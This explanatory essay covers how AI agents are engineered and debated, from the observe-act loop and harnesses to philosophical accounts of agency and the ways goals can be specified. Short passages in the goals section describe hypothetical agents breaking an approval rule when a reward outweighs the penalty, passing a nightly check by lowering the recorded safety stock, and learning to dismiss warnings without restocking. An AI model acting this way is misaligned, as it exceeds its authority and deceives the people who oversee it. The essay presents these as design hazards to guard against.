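# Agency as an engineering discipline: designing AI systems that pursue goals and make decisions

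## What an agent is and how engineers have built them

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it to reach a goal. A program that monitors a warehouse, orders parts when they run low and follows up on late deliveries is an agent. A program that sorts a list is not, because it follows the same procedure whatever happens around it. Researchers have designed artificial agents since the early 1970s, at first mainly as planners that worked on symbolic descriptions of the world. They later built programs with explicit beliefs and intentions, systems that learned from reward, and, from 2022, systems that combine language models with other software. The components of agents have changed much more than the loop of observing and acting that connects them.

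### The loop and its vocabulary

An agent observes, decides, acts, and then observes what happens next. Its environment is everything it can observe or affect, which for a software agent includes files, databases, tools, people and other agents. An observation is the information that reaches the agent at one step, and it usually covers only a small part of the environment. An action is anything the agent does that may change the environment or bring in new information, so database queries and purchases are both actions.

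The rule that connects the two is the policy. If the agent receives observation o₁, takes action a₁, receives o₂ and so on, then its policy π gives the next action from everything up to that point:

aₜ = π(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

A simple thermostat uses only the latest temperature from this history, but most useful agents need more of it. The policy is an abstract mapping from histories to actions, so a lookup table, a hand-written program and a neural network could all implement the same one. An engineer who knows an agent's policy knows what the agent will do in each situation, but not how it chooses.

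A goal is the outcome the agent should bring about, however it is written down. A reward is a number that a designer assigns to what happens at each step. An algorithm can then compare policies by their expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy can earn a high reward without achieving the goal. For example, a designer who wants a well-stocked factory but rewards each order placed will get a policy that orders too much.

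### One shortage, from start to finish

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent called Stock Replenisher that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. Each part has a safety stock, a reserve against swings in demand and slow suppliers. The agent starts work when it observes that the count of a part, such as a bearing, has dropped below that level.

The agent sends requests for quotes to several suppliers, and their replies come back as new observations. It chooses a supplier but has no authority to approve the price, so it sends the proposal to the procurement manager and waits, for two days in Prakash's example. Once the approval arrives, the agent places a purchase order stating the item, quantity, price and delivery date. Then it waits about three weeks, tracking the order until the goods arrive. The bearing count rises above the safety stock, and the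 agent has nothing more to do until the next shortage.

Nearly all of that time is spent waiting, and things change during the waits. The supplier may raise the price after the order has gone out, ask a question, or never answer. A fixed script handles only the cases its programmer foresaw, so the agent needs a policy that gives a sensible action for histories nobody listed in advance. The right action can depend on what has already happened. An email announcing a higher price calls for one response if the manager is still considering the quotes, and another if the manager has already approved the old price. The agent's own process may also crash or restart halfway through, so engineers add durable execution software, which records each finished step and lets the agent resume from there.

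### What a language model does alone, and what turns it into an agent

A language model takes in text and generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It does not store the conversation. Ross (2026) points out in *The Agentic Loop* that the builder must store the chat history, using software that sends the messages to the model, appends the reply to a record, and uses that record to continue the conversation.

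*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts language models with the expert systems of the 1980s. An engineer could give an expert system a new fact, which it would add to its knowledge base and reason from afterwards. A language model told that Google has a new chief executive can use the fact for the rest of that session, but its answers to the next user will not reflect it. A lasting change to the model itself requires further training, which is slow and costly.

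So a model on its own can write an excellent request for quotes, but it can't send the email. When a supplier replies two days later, the model has no record of the request to connect the reply to.

Bădică and colleagues list five additions: a profile (instructions that set the agent's role), memory, planning, tools and perception. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, Hashimoto (2026), a working programmer, defines an agent as a language model that can chat and invoke outside behaviour in a loop, and says a coding agent must at least be able to read files, run programs and make web requests.

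*From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) gives pseudocode for such a loop. The software around the model starts with the user's goal and a record of the task's state. On each pass, it assembles a context from that record, the stored memory and the operating rules, and gives it to the model, which proposes a next step. The software checks the proposal against the rules and repairs it if it breaks one. If the proposal is a tool call, such as sending an email to three suppliers, the software executes it, adds the result to the record and starts another pass. If the proposal is a final answer, the loop ends. If the agent reaches a set limit on passes without finishing, the software stops the loop and hands the problem on.

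In this design the model only proposes actions, and ordinary code carries them out. That code can block a purchase order that lacks the manager's approval before it reaches the supplier, whatever text the model has produced.

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Gabriel Chua of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), defines an agent as the model plus the harness. In the vocabulary above, the policy belongs to the two together. If the same model is given a different memory or set of tools, the same history may lead to a different action, so the result is a different agent.

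### How the field got here

The idea of agents as a way of writing software took shape around 1990. *Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) proposed a specialised form of object-oriented programming, the style in which a program consists of modules that send each other messages. In Shoham's version, the modules are agents whose internal state consists of beliefs, capabilities and commitments. Their messages come in fixed types, such as informing, requesting and offering. Shoham's trial language, AGENT-0, controls an agent with rules that combine a condition on incoming messages with a condition on current beliefs. For example, a rule might commit a stock-keeping agent to requesting quotes if a shortage notice arrives and the agent believes that no order is open.

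Shoham defines an agent as anything whose state someone views as made of mental components such as beliefs, so agenthood "is in the mind of the programmer". Even a light switch qualifies, since we can view it as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. Shoham considers this description coherent but useless, because we already understand the switch in simpler terms. To keep mental terms from being applied without purpose, Shoham sets three conditions for calling a machine component a "belief". There must be a precise theory of belief that roughly matches the everyday word, the component must be shown to obey the theory, and the theory must be shown to help in analysing or designing the machine.

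Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, surveyed the young field and worried that "agent" might become a noise word. They separated two usages. On the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by people or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some language;
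- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does not only respond.

Under the stronger notion, designers also conceive of the system or implement it using concepts usually applied to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

Stock Replenisher fits the weak notion well, though the price approval limits its autonomy. The stronger notion is easy to meet, because it requires only conceiving of the system in mental terms, as an engineer does who finds it useful to say that the agent believes the order has shipped. Shoham's conditions are harder to meet because they require a component that behaves as a belief should.

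Belief-desire-intention programs came closest to passing it. In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff gave each agent three data structures: beliefs (about the world), desires (its objectives), and intentions (the courses of action it has adopted). In the practical version, people write a library of plans beforehand. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition under which it applies, and a list of steps. An interpreter reads new events, finds the plans that fit, selects among them, carries out the next step, and drops any intention it has achieved or can no longer achieve. Designers choose the agent's commitment, meaning how firmly it should hold to an intention.

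Their largest example was OASIS, an air-traffic system with one agent for each arriving aircraft and others for tasks such as sequencing and wind modelling. Up to seventy or eighty agents ran at once. In 1995 it was in parallel trials at Sydney airport, using live radar data. Rao and Georgeff also report that replacing FORTRAN rules with plans in an air-combat simulator cut the time needed to change tactics from two months to less than a day. These are the builders' own figures, and the simulator result is evidence that such agents are easy to modify, not that they make good decisions.

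The plan library was the weak spot, because someone had to foresee each kind of situation and write a plan for it. In reinforcement learning, the designer instead supplies a reward, and an algorithm improves the policy by trial and error. For AlphaZero, a program that learned chess this way, the reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This works very well where failed trials do little harm, but no factory will let an agent place a million bad orders to learn purchasing.

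Language models offered a way around both problems because, after training on huge amounts of text, they could already make passable guesses about what to do with a supplier's email. ReAct, an influential pattern from 2022, alternates written reasoning with tool calls, so each new piece of reasoning can use the result of the last action. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern as a closed loop of thinking, acting and observing.

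Botti (2025), a veteran of the older field, argues in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that "agentic AI" is mostly a new label for what researchers had called intelligent agents for decades. This seems right as far as the definition goes, since the four properties of 1995 easily describe a 2026 purchasing agent. But as Bădică and colleagues observe, the older agents ran on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, while the newer ones draw on knowledge inside a model that nobody can easily inspect. An engineer debugging OASIS could find the plan it had executed, but a language model has no equivalent line to look up.

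That difference helps explain why attention moved to the harness. OpenAI was already using the word on 4 February 2026, when Chen (2026), in *Unlocking the Codex harness*, applied it to the loop and logic behind the company's coding agent, Codex. A day later Hashimoto, unsure whether an accepted term existed, used "harness engineering" for the habit of building a lasting fix every time an agent makes a mistake. On 11 February OpenAI published Lopopolo (2026), *Harness engineering*, an account of a team that built a software product with no hand-written code. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary with the same title, points out that OpenAI's article uses the word "harness" only once in its text, and raises the possibility that the term was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto's post.

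### What makes it engineering

Wooldridge and Jennings criticized how engineers built the reactive robots of their day. These robots responded directly to their surroundings without a central symbolic model of the world, and some worked impressively. But anecdotal accounts suggested that builders had to craft each one by hand through a long period of experiment, with no method they could reuse for the next. Treating agency as engineering requires, at a minimum, a stated goal, known components, tests, and analysis of failures.

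An agent's goal has to be definite enough that someone could tell whether the agent has met it. "Look after the bearings" is too vague, but a person can check the records to see whether an agent has met the goal "Keep every part above its safety stock, and place no order at a price the manager hasn't approved." Lopopolo lists specifying intent as one of a software team's main jobs once agents write the code, along with designing the agents' environment and building feedback loops.

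It is harder to build an agent from known components when one of them is a language model. Engineers can still know where the model sits in the system, what text goes into it, which tools its output can reach and which checks stand in between. Alenezi calls for tools with typed interfaces, which declare what inputs each tool accepts and what it returns, and for execution with the fewest permissions needed. These measures limit what an unexplained output can cause, but they don't make the model transparent.

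The same agent may act differently on two runs of the same task, so passing a test once is weak evidence that it works reliably. Alenezi recommends regression suites, sets of representative tasks that engineers rerun to catch new faults, along with traces that record every prompt, tool call, response and error. For the stock agent, the suite would include cases where a supplier raises the price after the order, an approval message arrives twice, and a supplier never replies.

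The trace matters most when something goes wrong. If the agent orders the same bearings twice after a restart, adding "be careful not to duplicate orders" to its instructions might help. A more reliable fix is to make the ordering tool reject a second order for the same shortage, and to add the case to the test suite. Hashimoto uses both kinds of fix. Each line in the agent instruction file for Ghostty, Hashimoto's terminal program, addresses a bad behaviour seen in an agent, and Hashimoto reports that the file almost completely resolved these behaviours. Lopopolo's team likewise found that the fix was almost never to try harder, and instead looked for the capability the agent lacked.

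In both reports, practitioners describe their own projects without a comparison group. Lopopolo warns that the autonomy the team reached depends heavily on how it had structured its code and tools, and that other teams shouldn't expect the same without similar investment. The team also doesn't yet know whether a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years.

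## The difference between agency and intelligence

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by acting. Intelligence, in the sense that matters most to an engineer, is the capacity to solve problems, including unfamiliar ones. A purchasing agent needs intelligence to tell a good quote from a bad one and agency to get the goods into the warehouse. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other, but it is easy to treat them as one property because people have plenty of both.

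"Intelligence" also has a more demanding sense. In *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli point out that if the word means a capacity for complex behaviour, AI systems uncontroversially have some intelligence. If it means genuine understanding, perhaps even conscious thought, whether they have any is much more disputed. Several disagreements about whether machines are intelligent depend on which sense the speaker has in mind.

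Simple organisms have agency with hardly any intelligence. Bacteria reliably avoid harmful substances, and in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) Dung counts this as pursuing a goal in a minimal sense. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the Venus flytrap as another example. In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton describe a sponge larva, which has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor itself.

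A system like AlphaFold has intelligence but little agency. It solves the very hard problem of working out protein structures but does nothing with the answers. Dung's human example is someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving the eyes. Such a person thinks and plans as before but has lost one component of agency, the ability to affect the world directly.

### Five test systems

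A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warmer. It restores the temperature whether an open window or a cold night cooled the room. Dung calls a system minimally goal-directed if there are states it aims for in many situations and maintains against disturbance, and if ascribing that goal to it helps someone predict, explain or control what it does. The thermostat maintains a state, but ascribing a goal to it helps very little, because we can explain the same behaviour just as briefly by describing its wiring. It has a trace of agency at most, and next to no intelligence. A pocket calculator solves harder problems than a thermostat but has less agency, because it doesn't seek out or maintain any state.

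Ascribing goals to a chess engine is much more useful. An opponent who can't follow the engine's millions of calculations can still predict a move by supposing that it wants to capture the queen. The engine also solves very hard problems, but only of one kind, and it can't pursue anything outside chess.

A trading program may have more agency than the chess engine but less intelligence. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) describes one that trades independently within strict limits and falls back on a prepared response, such as halting trades, when it detects unusual volatility or inconsistent data. Its rules could fit on a page. Such a program moves real money without anyone approving each trade, so it affects the world more than the chess engine does while solving much easier problems.

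Suppose someone asks a language model just once which of three quotes for bearings is best. The model can weigh price against delivery time, identify an odd payment term and explain its choice. It could have translated the contract just as easily. It can handle a wider range of problems than any other system discussed here, but it stops after one reply.

The same model can see the order through to delivery when it runs in a loop with purchasing tools, although the model itself has not changed. Chai and Railton draw the same contrast between early versions of ChatGPT, which only reacted to prompts, and later agents that could check cinema listings, read reviews, consider the user's tastes and buy a ticket.

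The loop makes agency possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) argues that agency depends on how components such as memory, tools and planning organise behaviour over time, and that people wrongly treat it as the sum of those components. A model may reason fluently without keeping any lasting commitment, and a memory system may store facts but fail to retrieve them when they matter. If the purchasing loop has every tool it needs but loses track of why it was ordering bearings, it has the components of an agent but pursues its goal badly.

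### Floridi's argument

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that AI has separated successful action from intelligence altogether. His argument begins with the old belief, stated in the abstract of his Moritz College of Law lecture *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, that acting intelligently requires being intelligent. For most of history this was a safe inference, since anyone who produced a decent summary of Dante, for example, had understood at least some of his work.

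Floridi's next premise is that machines now succeed at such tasks. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he had ChatGPT summarise *The Divine Comedy*. The summary was too long and arguably wrong about the genre, but he judged it better than a mediocre student's. The premise was plausible in early 2023 and is much better supported now.

The third premise is that the same result can come from different processes. In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), Floridi compares a person washing dishes with a dishwasher. A visitor who sees only the clean dishes can't tell which one washed them. Floridi also imagines a machine assembling a million-piece jigsaw of a famous painting. The side of each piece facing the machine is blank, so the machine is only matching shapes, but onlookers who see the picture emerge assume that it knows which pieces are sky.

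Floridi then claims that a language model processes texts without understanding them, because it works on their form and not on their meaning. In the 2023 article, he supports this partly with ChatGPT's mistakes, such as its foolish answer when asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter.

The argument depends most on this premise, which also seems the least secure. The example is a failure from early 2023, and Floridi notes that developers were already correcting such errors quickly. The dishwasher comparison doesn't help either, because if we can't infer anything about the process from clean dishes, we can't infer that understanding is absent. The jigsaw comparison assumes without argument that the pieces are blank. That leaves the philosopher John Searle's position, which Floridi endorses in the interview, that computers manipulate symbols without grasping what they mean. Chai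 and Railton's description of language models makes this less obvious. They say the layers can hold higher-order patterns that work rather like categories, and that models can use these patterns to answer "what if?" questions, though so far in a fairly shallow way. A further argument is therefore needed to get from "statistical" to "without understanding", even though these abilities don't prove that the models understand.

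The last premise is that these systems nonetheless act. Floridi observes that a sea wave makes a difference to the world but cannot learn to make a better one. ChatGPT could improve because its developers used reinforcement learning to tune its answers. Floridi concludes that "we have liberated agency from intelligence."

If intelligence means problem-solving, this conclusion is false, since a system that summarises Dante has solved a problem. Striano similarly says in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether solving problems amounts to intelligence probably depends on the definition one chooses. If intelligence means understanding, whether the conclusion is true depends on the claim about what happens inside the model. An engineer doesn't need to settle either question to accept the weaker claim that successful action is not by itself evidence of understanding. For example, a system can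 write a correct purchase order for bearings without this showing that it knows what a bearing is for.

### Has the separation happened, and are these systems agents?

Van Lier raises a different objection in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023). A chatbot produces meaningful text only when someone writes a suitable prompt, judges the result and asks for corrections. On this view, the user and the model form a single collaborative agent, with the user in charge, and that agent has intelligence because the user supplies it.

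The objection fits the chatbots of 2023 better than it fits a purchasing loop that runs for three weeks and stops once for approval. People still set the goal and choose the tools in that loop, but they contribute much less to each step. The argument also has a gap, because Van Lier grants that the model can generate text without understanding, and Floridi could reply that this was his whole claim. They disagree about whether the act in question is the model generating a text or the larger practice of producing a useful one.

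Van Lier's second complaint is about the word "agent". In an earlier article with J. W. Sanders, Floridi defined an agent as a system that initiates a change in its environment, and accepted that this definition does not distinguish a person from an earthquake. Van Lier objects that the term is then unnecessary, because "cause" or "force" would serve as well. Floridi and Sanders also gave stricter criteria, which require a system to be interactive, autonomous and adaptive. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that even these are too loose, because the tentacles of an octopus meet all three but are not agents.

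Philosophers of action usually require an agent to do more than have effects. Van Lier, following the philosopher Helen Steward, proposes that an agent is an entity that things can be "up to". An animal has to eat, but when it eats, which route it takes and how fast it moves are up to the animal. Its behaviour follows stable patterns that depend on its nature, history and surroundings, but it can depart from those patterns.

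It is hard to say whether a language model meets this standard. Its output follows patterns with an element of chance, which looks similar, but a die is also unpredictable and does not settle anything. Van Lier asks whether a model can decline to respond, or settle anything without a prompt, and leaves both questions open. A harness changes the practical situation, since an agent in a loop can wait or decide that no order is needed. But it is still unclear whether the waiting is up to the agent or to the engineer who wrote the loop. Van Lier finds the same question in self-driving laboratories, where software proposes experiments and a robot carries them out. One can call such a laboratory autonomous, or one can call it a higher level of automation because its equipment and methods fix in advance most of what it can try.

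Wong (2025), however, objects that writers on the subject, including Floridi, assume that artificial systems can act and never ask how that is possible. *Position* (2025) argues that language-model agents struggle to meet any criterion of agency. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* suggests that establishing agency in a machine may require the machine to learn through contact with the physical world, so that its inputs and internal states are not wholly constructed by its harness. An engineer can still call the purchasing loop an agent in the ordinary technical sense, but that label doesn't show whether the loop's actions are its own in the way a person's are.

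### Dung's agency profile

Dung avoids a single verdict by scoring systems on five dimensions:

- goal-directedness: the system has preferred states and acts to reach or keep them;
- autonomy: it starts its own activity and, at higher levels, relies on what it has learned more than on what its designer built in;
- efficacy: it affects the world without someone else acting for it;
- planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time;
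- intentionality: it acts for reasons, which on Dung's account calls for beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them.

Dung's "autonomy" requires more than acting without human intervention. A purchasing agent that rarely needs approval could still have little autonomy in Dung's sense because it has learned nothing for itself.

Goal-directedness has a demanding level as well as a minimal one. At the demanding level, a system represents the value of outcomes separately from its information about which actions lead to them, and combines the two:

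expected value of action a = Σ P(outcome | a) × V(outcome)

A goal-directed controller picks the action with the highest total value. A habitual controller has learned a value for each action directly. Suppose a factory orders bearings for a machine it makes, then stops making that machine. A goal-directed controller sets the value of having bearings to zero and stops ordering at once, while a habitual one keeps ordering until orders have turned out badly a few times. Psychologists run similar experiments on animals.

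Dung's own remarks about chatbots supply most of the middle column below. The right-hand column applies the same criteria to the purchasing loop.

| Dimension | Model answering one question | Same model in a purchasing loop |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: the goal of predicting text accurately explains its output | At least minimal: it keeps working toward full stock; the demanding level needs testing |
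| Autonomy | None: it waits for a prompt | Minimal: a low stock count starts it, with no person involved |
| Efficacy | None: someone else must act on the answer | Low: it places orders while people supervise |
| Planning | Very limited beyond the conversation | Some: each step depends on earlier ones over several weeks |
| Intentionality | Unsettled | Unsettled |

According to Dung, one system is more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Leaving intentionality aside, the loop is more of an agent than the single reply by this test. Many pairs of systems can't be ranked this way. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome is far better than a delivery robot at planning but has less efficacy, so there is no fact about which is more of an agent overall.

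Goal-directedness comes first among the five. A robot that moved at random would start its own activity and affect the world, but Dung does not count it as an agent because it would pursue no goal.

The profile also shows that agency without intelligence is possible but limited in kind. Bacteria have the first three dimensions in a minimal form, but planning and intentionality, on Dung's account, require a fair amount of intelligence even at their lowest levels. A system without that intelligence can seek goals, start actions and affect its surroundings, but it can't plan a purchase that takes three weeks.

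Dung seems to score planning by two different tests. Dung holds that planning counts toward agency only if the system has learned which steps serve which ends, but also treats AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, as able to plan simply because it simulates future play. AlphaGo passes both tests because it learned. An older chess engine with hand-written rules also searches many moves ahead, so it appears to pass the second test but fail the first.

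### Bent's case for redefining the word

Wooldridge and Jennings feared in 1995 that "agent" might become a noise word, and Bent argues that it now has. She cites two papers from the same major conference. One uses "agents" for a hierarchy of language models that make medical decisions, and the other for programs that learn games such as hide and seek by reinforcement learning. Companies also define the term differently. Anthropic's definition requires a language model to direct its own processes and tool use, while the definition used by LangChain, a software company, requires only that a model decide an application's control flow. As a result, benchmarks for agents measure different things, and Bent worries that lawmakers will copy whichever definition they encounter first.

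Her remedy is a threshold followed by a scale. To count as an agent at all, a system must meet three requirements:

- its actions change its environment in a lasting and measurable way;
- it pursues objectives through several planned steps, and its goals adapt to circumstances;
- it maintains a representation of the state of its environment, which persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

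Systems that pass are rated threshold, intermediate or advanced for environmental interaction, goal complexity, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. Bent calls the result "agenticness" to avoid the philosophical debate about agency.

A thermostat changes its environment but fails the other two requirements. The model answering one question fails all three, since it changes nothing by itself. Bent places the trading program at the threshold level of autonomy. She treats language models with tools as an edge case that qualifies if their tools have real effects, they keep clear track of the state of things, and their behaviour goes beyond pattern matching. The purchasing loop probably qualifies, largely because its harness keeps a record. Two systems built on the same model could differ in whether they count as agents.

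The chess engine is harder to classify. It plans many steps ahead, but its goal of winning is fixed, and Bent rules out fixed optimisation targets. Yet she accepts a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, though its only objective is a clean floor. She also excludes old expert systems partly because they cannot learn, although learning isn't among her three requirements and she says the vacuum cleaner cannot improve with experience either. If one careful author has trouble applying the threshold consistently, a whole field is unlikely to apply it more consistently.

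Bent also expects critics to object that a stricter definition would exclude useful research, that five dimensions oversimplify, and that nobody could enforce the new usage. She answers the last objection by saying that researchers can adopt the framework where they find it useful. That seems right for the scale, on which authors would state which dimensions they are studying and to what degree. Readers who are told that a system keeps state for weeks, places orders and does not learn know much more about it than readers who are told that it is an "agent", wherever the threshold for agency lies.

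### Acting as a way of becoming intelligent

Dung, Bent and Floridi all describe systems as they are. Chai and Railton ask how systems become intelligent, and their answer links intelligence to agency. They list seven capacities that make up agency: representing the environment, having goals, assigning expected values to available actions, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from feedback, and doing all this with some independence. A motion-sensitive light switch scores close to zero on these capacities, while a robot vacuum that maps a room and responds to dust scores low but counts as an agent.

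Their central claim is that action is also a form of experiment. An agent acts because it expects a certain result, and it can correct that expectation when the result differs. Suppose the purchasing agent expects a supplier to deliver in 10 days and the goods take 20. If it corrects half of each error, its next estimate is 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 15 days. The agent has learned something about this supplier that may not have been in any document and that it could find out only by ordering.

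Chai and Railton apply the same reasoning to evolution. The earliest agents had to solve at least the problems of surviving and reproducing where they lived. Acting gave them feedback that improved their problem-solving, which in turn allowed more ambitious action. On this account, intelligence could not have emerged without agency developing alongside it.

AlphaZero is Chai and Railton's main artificial example. It learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and reached championship level with moves no one had taught it. They report that, according to its developers, the system improved as human input was removed. This is good evidence that a machine can get better at solving problems by acting, but weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because a board game has exact rules and a clear winner, losing does no harm, and what AlphaZero learned applied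 only to such games.

Language models, however, acquired a much wider range of abilities than AlphaZero, mostly by predicting text that people had written. Chai and Railton acknowledge how far this training has gone, and consider it an open question how much further scale alone can take it. One could reply on their behalf that much of the text records what people learned by acting, so the models learned from the results of agency without exercising it. Developers have also added training by reward, as Floridi noted of ChatGPT. Agency therefore looks like one important route to intelligence, and perhaps a necessary one for skills that nobody has written down, such as handling objects in an unfamiliar kitchen.

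Even when a system's intelligence came from acting, it depended on acting only during development. The system can keep what it learned after its engineers take away its means of acting. For example, a program that mastered chess through self-play could serve purely as an adviser that evaluates positions. An agent can also act all day and learn nothing lasting. Unless the harness stores the supplier's 20-day delivery time and presents it at the next shortage, the purchasing agent will again expect delivery in 10 days.

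## Goals, authority and autonomy

An agent gets a goal from someone, permission to do some things and not others, and some freedom to work unsupervised. Engineers can set these three separately, and a problem with any one of them can make an agent, such as one that handles purchasing, go wrong.

### One goal in six forms

A person can understand the instruction "Keep every part above its safety stock, and place no order at a price the manager hasn't approved", but a machine may need the goal in another form. The table shows six such forms, with invented numbers.

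| Form | The stock goal in that form |
|---|---|
| Set point | Bearing count = 400 |
| Logical description of a state | For every part p, count(p) ≥ safety(p); for every order o, the manager has approved price(o) |
| Reward function | Each day: −1 for every bearing missing from the safety stock, −100 for every order at an unapproved price |
| Utility function | For the whole quarter: 100 if production never stopped, otherwise 0, minus the cost of parts in thousands of dollars |
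| Instruction in ordinary language | The sentence quoted above |
| Acceptance test | A program that reads the records every night and passes if no part is short and every order matches an earlier approval |

A set point is a target for one measured quantity. If the set point is 400 bearings, the controller compares the number on the shelf with 400 and orders the difference. If delivery takes three weeks and the controller checks the shelf once a day, it will order the same missing bearings about 21 times before the first delivery arrives. Counting goods already on order solves that problem, but a set point still can't represent prices or approvals. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes software that manages groups of servers in a similar way. The software compares the servers' observed state with a desired state and applies corrections that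 a developer chose beforehand.

A logical description can cover every part and the price rule. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that makes the description true. But 401 bearings and 40,000 bearings satisfy it equally well, and if one part is unobtainable, the whole description is false, so it gives no reason to buy the others. Foster points out that engineers must also supply a formal model of the states and of what each action changes. That is feasible for a spacecraft but much harder for suppliers, whose replies are difficult to predict.

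Reward functions allow for degrees of success, but they treat a prohibition as a penalty that other rewards can outweigh. Suppose the factory will be 50 bearings short for three days. The agent loses 150 points for the shortage and 100 for an unapproved order, so a policy that maximises reward will break the rule if doing so prevents the shortage. Even with a penalty of 1,000 points, it would break the rule to prevent a shortage of that size lasting more than 20 days. Engineers don't always write the reward themselves. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) mentions inverse reinforcement learning, which reconstructs a reward function from observed behaviour. An agent trained this way on the manager's past orders might also pick up the manager's bad habits.

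A utility function scores whole outcomes, which makes it useful for weighing risks. Suppose one supplier charges $10,000 and has an 80% chance of delivering in time, while another charges $20,000 and is certain to. If uninterrupted production is worth 100 and each $1,000 spent subtracts 1, the expected utilities are 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 and 100 − 20 = 80, so the agent chooses the second supplier. If uninterrupted production were worth 40, the expected utilities would be 22 and 20, and the agent would choose the first. The function doesn't show where the value of production came from, although researchers sometimes infer such values from people's choices. This one also omits the manager's approval.

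The ordinary sentence includes the approval rule, but it leaves open whether approval at $4.00 covers a price of $4.02 and what the agent should do if the manager never answers. A language model will fill these gaps with guesses about normal business practice, many of them good. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses "underspecification" for how far a system can accomplish a goal without instructions on how to do it, and treats it as one mark of greater agency. So some of what the sentence omits is what the manager wanted to delegate.

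An acceptance test also leaves the method open and checks the result. Engineers use such tests to agree with coding agents on what counts as "done". But a test detects only what it examines, so an agent with access to the database could pass by lowering the recorded safety stock. The supplier may also have shipped an unapproved order before the nightly check finds it. A sensible design would combine a sentence instructing the model, a check on the records, and code that stops an unapproved order from going out.

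### What the system comes to pursue

All six forms record a designer's objective, the standard by which people build, train or select a system. The system's own goal, if it has one, is the outcome its decisions steer toward. The two can differ even when the designer has stated the objective perfectly.

Engineers might train a purchasing agent in a simulated warehouse where every shortage also triggers an on-screen warning, and reward it for keeping the shelves full. In the simulation, a policy that aims to fill the shelves and one that aims to clear the warning will act the same way and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. In a real warehouse, where staff can dismiss warnings by hand, the second policy may dismiss them without restocking the shelves. This fault differs from a badly chosen reward, such as one for every order placed, because the reward here was right but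 the agent learned a different goal that happened to fit it.

A system can also serve its designer's objective without having any goal of its own. Ants evolved the instincts to build complex societies, but presumably no ant is trying to build one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this competence without comprehension. A purchasing policy would be similar if it had learned to order in the right situations without representing why stock matters. An engineer can therefore learn from the reward function what training favoured, but still has to test what the trained system will do when circumstances change.

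### Popa's argument that the goals are ours

The philosopher Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that the goals an artificial agent pursues are ultimately human goals. She distinguishes two senses of "autonomy". In engineering, a system is autonomous if it works without human intervention, even if it only runs a fixed sequence of operations. In a more demanding sense, an autonomous system acts to achieve goals in its environment and may even set goals itself. Popa connects agency with this second sense and asks where the goals come from.

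Animals have goals such as survival and reproduction, which biology can explain without a designer. AI systems have goals because people chose a problem and built something to solve it. Popa says that any goal such a system sets for itself is a subgoal that helps it reach the goal it was designed for. She applies this even to imaginary artificial organisms that reproduce. If scientists gave them this ability because it was cheaper than building each generation, the offspring would exist to serve the scientists' project. Any account of what an AI system is doing must therefore mention human goals, and moral responsibility stays with people.

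Popa uses this to answer the worry about a "responsibility gap". If a machine learns behaviour that no programmer could foresee, perhaps nobody is responsible for the harm it does. In one of her cases, a toy robot learns to run around a flat and injures a child. An investigator who looks only at the robot's learned operations might find no one to blame. But people designed the robot to entertain a child, and it should do that without endangering the child. The designers can be answerable for the child's safety even if they didn't anticipate each movement.

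The claim about subgoals is the weak step. Clearing the red warning is not a subgoal of keeping the shelves full, because it gets in the way of that goal. The behaviour resulted from human choices, but no human wanted it. Popa could reply that the behaviour is a failure when measured against the human goal, which is true and is the right way to judge it. However, an engineer who assumed that the agent pursues the designer's goal would predict its next action wrongly. The origin of a goal also doesn't settle whose it is, since people acquire goals from parents and employers, and those goals can become their own.

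Her conclusion about responsibility can hold without that step. Chan and colleagues reject the view that designers fully control what their systems do, but still hold that recognising a system's agency does not shift moral responsibility onto it. They draw a comparison with employers who are liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. A company can be responsible for an agent's behaviour because it chose to deploy the agent, whether or not it shared the agent's goal.

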